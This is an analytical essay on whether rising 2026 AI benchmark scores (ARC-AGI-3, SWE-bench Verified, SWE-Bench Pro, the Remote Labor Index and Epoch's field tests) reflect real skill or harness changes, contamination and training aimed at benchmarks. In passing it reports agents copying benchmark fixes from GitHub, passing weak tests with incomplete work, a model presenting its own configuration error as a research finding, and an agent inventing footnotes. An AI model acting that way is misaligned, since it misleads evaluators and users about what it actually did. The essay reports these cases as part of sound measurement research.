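Every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At the time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players. By April it had switched to the median player, and the top score became 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference matters little because both scores are so low. An agent that completes only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a person, earns 6.7% for that game. Doing this in one game out of 13 would give it about 0.50%.

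Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the next models' scores as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Two weeks after Sol, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it also completed five public games that no model had finished before. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists more recent models but doesn't label the harness.

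| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not labelled |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not labelled |
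| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not labelled |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not labelled |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not labelled |

Astra scores 99.95% on the same list, which matches its Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% may come from similar set-ups. Three companies now have models at that level. Many other models still score far lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

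### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's two scores come from the same model tested under two conditions, so the 37-point difference doesn't show progress over time. ARC Prize tests every developer's models with the Standard harness, which discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes in the model's visible reply. The version that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

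The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these are *retained reasoning*, which keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it.

OpenAI had already tested the two features on GPT-5.6 Sol, where they raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to about a sixth. Without them, the model could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness, Sol completed all six levels.

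Astra's results at different settings for reasoning effort show how much memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning hardly changed the score with the Provider Adapter and mostly raised it with the Standard harness, although Astra did better there with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

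OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was run on the Standard harness and Astra on a different one, described in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how this comparison spread, including through TNW's own coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap falls from 92 points to 55, so the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

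Which harness is fairer depends partly on what it contains. ARC Prize had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. In its early tests, one that Duke University researchers built for a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The higher score partly measures the researchers' ingenuity. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, therefore objects to any harness made for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer if developers disclose the settings and the cost.

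Retained reasoning and compaction fit Chollet's rule, since OpenAI uses both in its own products. Human testers could also remember what they had just been thinking, so the Standard harness gives models a handicap that people didn't have. That harness is still useful for comparing models, because differences between developers' memory features don't affect the result. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

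Better record-keeping produced large gains with no new training, which supports the idea that agents are weak partly because they lack memory. Lack of memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra scored 55 points more than Sol with the same Standard harness.

### General skill or practice at similar games

The models changed between March and September. They may have become better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, or developers may have trained them on games like these after ARC Prize published the format.

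Astra's play looks like general skill. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more experiments than people, even when they eventually won. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording, for example, which cell to click to shorten a mechanism and the order in which to move several mechanisms. Opus 5 had also turned game rules into algebra.

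This skill may come partly from programming. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. On the maze game tu93, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against the game. The entry that won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source solutions also treated each game as an interactive coding problem, using a small open model. If an agent can turn a game into a program, practice at coding helps it in games that nobody trained it to play. This would be cross-domain transfer from coding, the field with the most training environments, to games, the reverse of experiments that trained models on games and tested them on mathematics.

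The first argument for practice is that ARC-AGI-3 would work well as a training environment. It meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, since a developer can restart a game at will, run it very fast and score it automatically. ARC Prize's software is publicly available and runs at more than 1,000 frames per second. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports over a million games played. A developer could have agents write thousands of similar games and train a model on them without seeing the private ones.

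*ARC-AGI-3* warns about this, which it calls *domain-specific overfitting*. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had already benefited from something similar, intentionally or not, on its two earlier benchmarks. In those puzzles, each number from 0 to 9 stands for a colour. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one, it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. The model had clearly met the format in training, but it could have done so through published puzzles and discussions of them in its pretraining data, without Google training it on millions of practice puzzles.

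Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement, and OpenAI's statements don't settle whether Astra practised similar games. OpenAI states that the two settings in Astra's harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this describes the harness, not the training. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work in general terms and doesn't mention practice on similar games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers its notes, tools and efficiency, but not its training data. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard "to the extent possible", but its ability to do so is limited without access to training data.

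The dates fit both explanations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 as the first model developed after the format became public. But ARC Prize had released three preview games in July 2025, so developers could have started earlier. Models were also improving at many other kinds of long agent tasks.

Models with similar scores on ARC Prize's older puzzles can differ widely at its games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but it is too large to come from a difference in skill at inferring rules from a picture, which both models evidently have. Sonnet must also have either practice at these games or a broader ability to act,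 remember and plan over many turns.

In March, ARC Prize argued that models were still bound to task-specific training and could automate only fields where they had both broad knowledge and an exact measure of success. If this was right, a model would have needed practice at similar games to match people so soon at games with no familiar content. In September, ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". These views are consistent only if ARC Prize thought Astra differed in kind from the models it had tested six months earlier, and it did describe Astra as a step change.

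### Testing the same models on other games

A model that has become better at exploring in general should also do better in games that developers had less reason to target. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored about 20 times as much as Opus 4.8 and well above Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored about 20%. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4 there, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

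In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on genre-specific data, though he says the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a game with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that a worse result in one game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

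The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, and the same improvement might barely raise scores on a collection that counted completed levels. But squaring can't explain why Opus 5 led Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 and not on Witness. At least part of its advantage on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have been specific to that kind of game.

Some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 for models may come from reading the grids rather than from exploring. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a set of games with hidden rules, also reports results on text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. People's advantage in efficiency over models did not reappear in the text versions. These versions don't reproduce the original logic exactly, since some of it is spatial, but the result suggests that people did better on the original games partly because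 they are good at reading pictures.

Commercial games test other abilities, such as pursuing a goal for a very long time. Pokémon, in which the player crosses a large world, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of opponents, has become a common test of this. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed roughly 800 hours to finish Pokémon Blue for the first time and about half as long on a second run. Its harness helped it a lot by reading the game's memory and giving the model a text description of the map. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the series' first games, with a harness that used only the image on the screen.

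Pokémon is a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar games, however. FireRed came out in 2004 and many guides to it are online, so a model can have learned the rules, the map and the best strategy before it starts playing. The hard parts are reading the screen, remembering what has happened and not getting stuck. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source harness, notes that Fable 5 beat FireRed from screenshots but couldn't complete every ARC-AGI-3 game. A model can therefore do well at a long, well-documented game and still have trouble with a short one whose rules are unknown.

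Strands Agents also claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 using the Strands harness. ARC Prize didn't run that test, and the private games are closed to most outsiders, so Strands probably used the easier public ones. The result still suggests that Opus 5's score of 30.16% understated what the model could do with better tools and memory.

Slay the Spire comes closer to a test of adaptation. In this card game, the player builds a deck while fighting through a random series of enemies, so no two runs are the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the game while operating a computer. Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Sol therefore could not have practised on the sequel's exact cards and enemies, but it may have learned from the first game, whose players have written about strategy for years. This win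 was also a single success, recorded by the business professor Ethan Mollick, and people tend to publish successes more than failures. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules the player rewrites by pushing words around, Sol had completed only the first stages.

### What a high score means once the format is public

The same score is weaker evidence of general skill after developers have had a chance to practise. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model explores well in general or only in games like those it has trained on. While the format is secret, a general explorer might have a 90% chance of doing well and a narrow one a 5% chance (all these figures are invented). A good result then raises the probability of general skill to

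0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

Once developers can train on thousands of similar games, the narrow model's chance might rise to 80%. The same good result then raises the probability of general skill only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

This is hardly more than the 50% the observer started with. A model can't memorise solutions to the private games, but it can still learn habits that suit the format, such as trying each key once, looking for the shape that moves and expecting level 2 to build on level 1.

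The March scores don't have this problem. Some developers may already have practised on the preview games, but that would have raised the scores, and every model still failed games that members of the public could finish in minutes. The failures showed a real gap between the models' skill at coding and mathematics and their ability to learn a simple game, even if the harness made the gap look wider than it was.

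The later scores still show at least strong in-domain generalisation. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, so even a model that had practised on similar games would have to discover new rules in each one, and Astra did so with fewer actions than most people. This ability came from the kinds of training developers already use. If practice explains it, developers closed a striking gap within months once somebody supplied a cheap environment with a reliable grader, as we would expect if the strong claim about environment selection is right. Dwarkesh Patel could answer that human testers needed no practice games.

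If general skill explains these results, models can become competent in a field without training environments built for it, and their uneven abilities depend less on developers' choices than the strong claim implies. But ARC Prize itself notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most work. Success at them doesn't show that an agent could work out what to do in an unfamiliar office, where other people act while it works and nobody tells it when a task is complete.

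A developer could help settle the question by publishing which games a model trained on. Outsiders could test old and new models on games in a format that no developer has seen. They would have to give every model the same memory features and run the tests soon after writing the games, because practice can affect later scores more than the first ones.

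## Audits of benchmarks that developers train towards

Developers could prepare for ARC-AGI-3 once its format was public, and they have had much longer to prepare for the main coding benchmarks. Rising scores on these benchmarks may reflect better programming or only better preparation. Auditors have reviewed two of them, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, problem by problem, and their findings help explain how models earned some of their points.

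### How a public test becomes a training target

SWE-bench's problems have the same form as the pandas bug, and anyone can turn other projects' past repairs into similar practice tasks. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that the collections R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench together supply tens of thousands of these tasks. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) lists several models that specialise in them. Training on tasks that resemble a public test is called *benchmark-targeted training*.

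Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that people "take inspiration from the evals" because they want a new model's scores to look great at its release, so they ask what training would help. He thought they did this inadvertently. He said that this, combined with poor generalisation, could explain why models do better on tests than at real work. Karpathy considers it inevitable that teams build environments close to whatever the benchmarks cover. Neither estimated how much training is aimed at benchmarks in this way.

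The benchmark that developers train towards changes when they change which one they report. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, notes that developers were moving to SWE-Bench Pro as their models approached the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified. The move gave developers a reason to train their models on longer repairs in more programming languages.

Training data can also include the test itself, which researchers call *contamination*. SWE-bench's problems come from popular public projects that developers also use as pretraining data. A model may therefore have been trained on a bug report and its fix without anyone intending to train it on the test.

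An invented example shows how to separate these effects from a real gain in skill. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on three equally hard sets of problems:

| Problems | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public test | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| New problems in the same format | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| New problems in a different format | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

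Contamination accounts for the 10 points that disappear on new problems. Practice with the format accounts for the next 15, and the last 15 are a gain in programming that also appears elsewhere. The calculation works only if the three sets are equally hard, which they seldom are in real comparisons.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and an early agent, SWE-agent, solved 12.5% of them. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of the sounder ones as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on that set had reached 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

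OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They judged 82 of them (59.4%) to have serious flaws. In 49, the tests required details of the original fix that the instruction did not give. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, so a working solution fails if it gives the function another name. In 26, the tests checked features that the instruction did not mention. One instruction describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two other fixes that the programmer had made at the same time.

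These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without seeing the fix first, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the instruction didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, a popular web framework, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce an original fix or exact details of an instruction for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only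 a problem's identification number.

OpenAI published examples of this recall but not how often it happened, so its audit can't show how many points contamination added overall. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth about 6 points, as much as the record had risen in those six months. This makes OpenAI's conclusion that the latest gains came mostly from memory plausible, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about the whole rise from 12.5%.

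Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stricter tests, partly by inventing wrong patches that passed the old tests and then finding inputs that exposed them. One problem involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password got full credit. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

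Estimates of this bias depend on how thoroughly auditors test for it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which relied on an earlier set of extra tests, put the overestimate at only 2.3%. Stricter tests also risk bringing back the opposite flaw, rejecting valid alternative solutions. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that did this, but they relied largely on language models to decide which solutions were valid.

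### Disguising the code

If models recognise SWE-bench's projects, changing how the code looks should lower their scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reworded each bug report, renamed the project's files and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. The program still behaved the same way and had the same bug.

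| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

(The Gemini model attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of contamination.)

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the bug report made almost no difference. The models needed many more steps to navigate the code. In one Django problem, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

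Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made problems harder. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that appeared after its release, and it solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is good evidence that the earlier loss came from familiarity with the original problems, though it is based on one small model and few solved problems.

Part of the lost score, however, reflects familiarity with a project rather than memory of specific answers. A programmer who knows Django well also fixes its bugs faster, and would also struggle if somebody renamed everything in it. This familiarity is useful in real work on popular projects, but not in a company's private code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models could identify the relevant file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for other projects. Much of what looks like recall is therefore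 probably good guessing or general familiarity.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less prone to contamination. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The public problems come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. OpenAI recommended the test in February 2026, after finding that models recalled material from it less often and that none could recite a complete fix.

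OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may come from changes in test conditions, because Deng and colleagues list several 2025 models at around 42%, including GPT-5 at 41.8%.

OpenAI's software flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher then decided whether it was broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable as written.

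The flaws push scores in different directions:

| Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the instruction leaves out | Lowers it, except for models that remember or guess the original fix |
| The instruction points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers it in the same way |
| Tests check only part of the requested change | Raises it, because incomplete work passes |
| The instruction gives away the solution | Raises it |
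| The agent can find the original fix online or in the project's history | Raises it |
| The fix was in the training data | Raises it |

A high score on a test with many unfair problems is suspicious. Among OpenAI's reviewers, the agents judged 4.1% of the benchmark to be flawed mainly because of weak tests, and the engineers judged 9.4%. That leaves about 24% of problems that wrongly reject good work, so an agent that solved everything else would score about 76%. The record was 80.3%, which means at least about 4 points came from problems that a good programmer should usually have failed. Lucky guesses, memory or copying could explain some of these points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

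Staff at Scale AI and Reflection then repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 problems and discarded 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Engineers corrected instructions but didn't rewrite tests to match them. When a confirmed flaw prompted a correction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original version had to solve the problem from the new text alone.

The repairs revealed ability that broken tests had hidden. One problem asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved this problem until the instruction said to remove ".app", after which all five systems tested solved it. On the 642 remaining problems, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. This score isn't directly comparable with 80.3%, because the models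 had improved too and clearer instructions make problems easier.

Dan and colleagues also measured the effect of copying. With internet access, one frontier model copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these, or about two-thirds. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on the full benchmark, so copying inflated the score considerably. Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training, and V2's problems and fixes are all older than the models that attempted them.

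### Public problems against private and fresh ones

Testing models on problems they can't have seen avoids the need to prove what they remember. Deng and colleagues included 276 problems from start-ups' private code. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public problems and 15.7% on the private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. The models may have remembered some of the public problems, but the private code may also be harder to work with, and Deng and colleagues had no way to adjust for that. A difference in difficulty could also explain why GPT-5.4-mini scored 30 points lower on the fresh issues in Chen and colleagues' experiment than on SWE-bench Verified.

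The newest comparison uses problems that no one had ever solved in public. For Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineers wrote 100 change requests for projects they knew well, together with their own unpublished solutions. The typical request is 148 words long and needs 471 changed lines. Graders give partial credit, and the company behind the test, the freelance network Toptal, keeps 76 of the problems private. Three models appear in both this test and SWE-Bench Pro V2:

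| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2, problems solved | ExpertCrowd-SWE, average score | ExpertCrowd-SWE, attempts with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% | 3.8% |

Vrdoljak and colleagues picked the final 100 problems for being hard for current models, so the difference doesn't measure contamination. It does show that a near-perfect score on an old test reveals little about harder work. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Astra on V2 but 17 points lower on these 100 problems. The effort settings and harnesses also differed, but a test can't reliably rank strong models when they all get nearly perfect scores.

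ExpertCrowd-SWE also comes closest to an example of coding scores holding up on new problems. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and Astra 63.7% on changes whose solutions had never been online, so neither could have memorized the answers. Both had probably seen the projects in training, since nearly all of the code is public, so they may still have had the advantage that Chen and colleagues' disguise removes.

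Results on another set of problems are also evidence against simple recitation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used two measures of similarity to compare models' solutions with the original ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.10 and 0.16, far below what copying from memory would produce.

### A skill or only a score

Audits are much better at detecting memorised answers than practice on similar tasks. An auditor can catch a model that recites a fix it has seen or uses a name it wasn't given. A model that has practised on 50,000 similar repairs from other projects leaves no such trace, because it has never seen the test's own problems. The disguise experiment can't detect this practice either. The disguised tasks still consist of a bug report, a project and hidden tests, so habits that suit that format still work.

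The score inflation that auditors have documented comes mainly from remembered fixes, familiar projects, copying and weak tests. Only the weak tests seem like something that training environments might teach a model to exploit, and the auditors didn't examine whether environments had done so. This partly supports the rival explanation that uneven pretraining data inflates scores on public tests. It is weaker evidence about the source of the ability that remains without the inflation. DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept 92% of its score on disguised code, but it could have learned to program from pretraining, environments or both.

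Isolating the effect of environments requires testing the same model before and after training in them. Surge AI did this with Kimi K2.7 Code, and the gains it reported are better evidence than any audit that environments can teach a skill.

Scale AI keeps another 858 SWE-Bench Pro problems private, from projects similar to the public ones, so that it can check for overfitting. If models did much worse on these problems, contamination would be the likely cause. Practice on the format could still explain their scores if they did equally well. Showing whether the skill extends beyond that format would require work in another form, such as changes that a project's maintainers have to accept.

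## Field studies of agents on real work

On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published the results of testing six models on work that its own staff do. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

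OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same day, for projects such as valuation workbooks and investment memos. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI had also trained it to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. By then developers were no longer neglecting office work, so the shortfall needs a more specific explanation.

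### Work at a research institute

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of testing, from October. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

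The score is the percentage of rubric items that the work meets, judged by the criteria that apply to employees. Epoch AI would hand a task over to an agent that scored 100% on it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues write that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it.

A model that meets 65% of rubric items can still rarely produce finished work. If a task has ten items and the model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it has about a 1.3% chance of meeting all ten (0.65^10). To deliver flawless work half the time, it would have to meet each item with a probability of about 93%. Real rubric items aren't independent, but a model can improve a lot on individual items and still produce work that people need to check.

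The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but it produced a chart with far too much on it, while a staff designer made a simple one. Openly available models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

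Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and every task counted equally, the leading average would have been about 68%. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test difficult, but it also leaves some of their progress out of the average.

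These are 11 tasks from one small institute, which also set the standard. The models could not ask questions or revise a draft, as employees usually can. An informal trial in February suggests that feedback would not have been enough for the models of that time. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article from data he supplied, then gave it two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments in all. Claude added the missing graphs and links but introduced new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather start from scratch.

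The agents also failed Ho's other two tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of the rebuilt model's predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes. Agents have become much better at using computers since then, so that last failure is weak evidence about current agents.

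### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and all the files needed. Three human evaluators then vote on whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass this vote.

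When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, as reported in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 acceptable pieces of work to 38. The evaluators' question stayed the same, but the conditions for the agents did not:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
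|---|---|---|
| Best automation rate | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $150 for Fable 5, $50 for other models |
| Harness | Either a command line or control of a screen | Both together, in the companies' own coding tools |
| Second agent that criticises the work | No | Yes |

The second agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the second is satisfied or the budget runs out. Part of the sixfold rise may therefore come from better conditions. Three models ran under the new conditions, with rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Fable 5 had a larger budget to cover its more expensive tokens, but the difference between models looks real.

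In Scale Labs' analysis of the earlier agents, 45.6% of failed projects were poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. Most of the successful projects involved sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing or data retrieval.

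A model can do well on one test of professional work and badly on another. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of job tasks, but its best rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but don't think a high score would mean AI could take over a whole profession. For example, the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with the client.

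### Two ways of scoring Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a collection of 1,490 professional assignments, shows how easily a change in scoring could be mistaken for progress. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an unofficial summary from June, reports that the best set-up, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2% of assignments. The pass rate on the hardest tier was 2.6%, which is apparently an average across set-ups.

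In November OpenAI reported results for Agents' Last Exam on a partial-credit measure instead. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a set of 122 tasks. A partial-credit score can be far higher than a pass rate for the same work, as it was on OSWorld 2.0, so the June and November results are not directly comparable.

The November comparison has a smaller problem too. Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113 (an invented figure), scores of 0% or 100% on all nine would move its average by

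9/122 × 50 ≈ 3.7 points

That would shrink or widen Astra's lead considerably without reversing it.

### Coding outside the tests

Programming has had good training environments for longer than almost any other field. If agents do much worse in real programming than on coding tests, a lack of coding environments can't be the whole reason.

METR tested AI's effect on software development with a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

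Those developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old. METR began a larger trial later that year and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these later estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some work because they didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. If AI would have helped most with that work, leaving it out made AI look less useful. The trial therefore became harder to run as the tools improved, and it doesn't give a figure for current agents.

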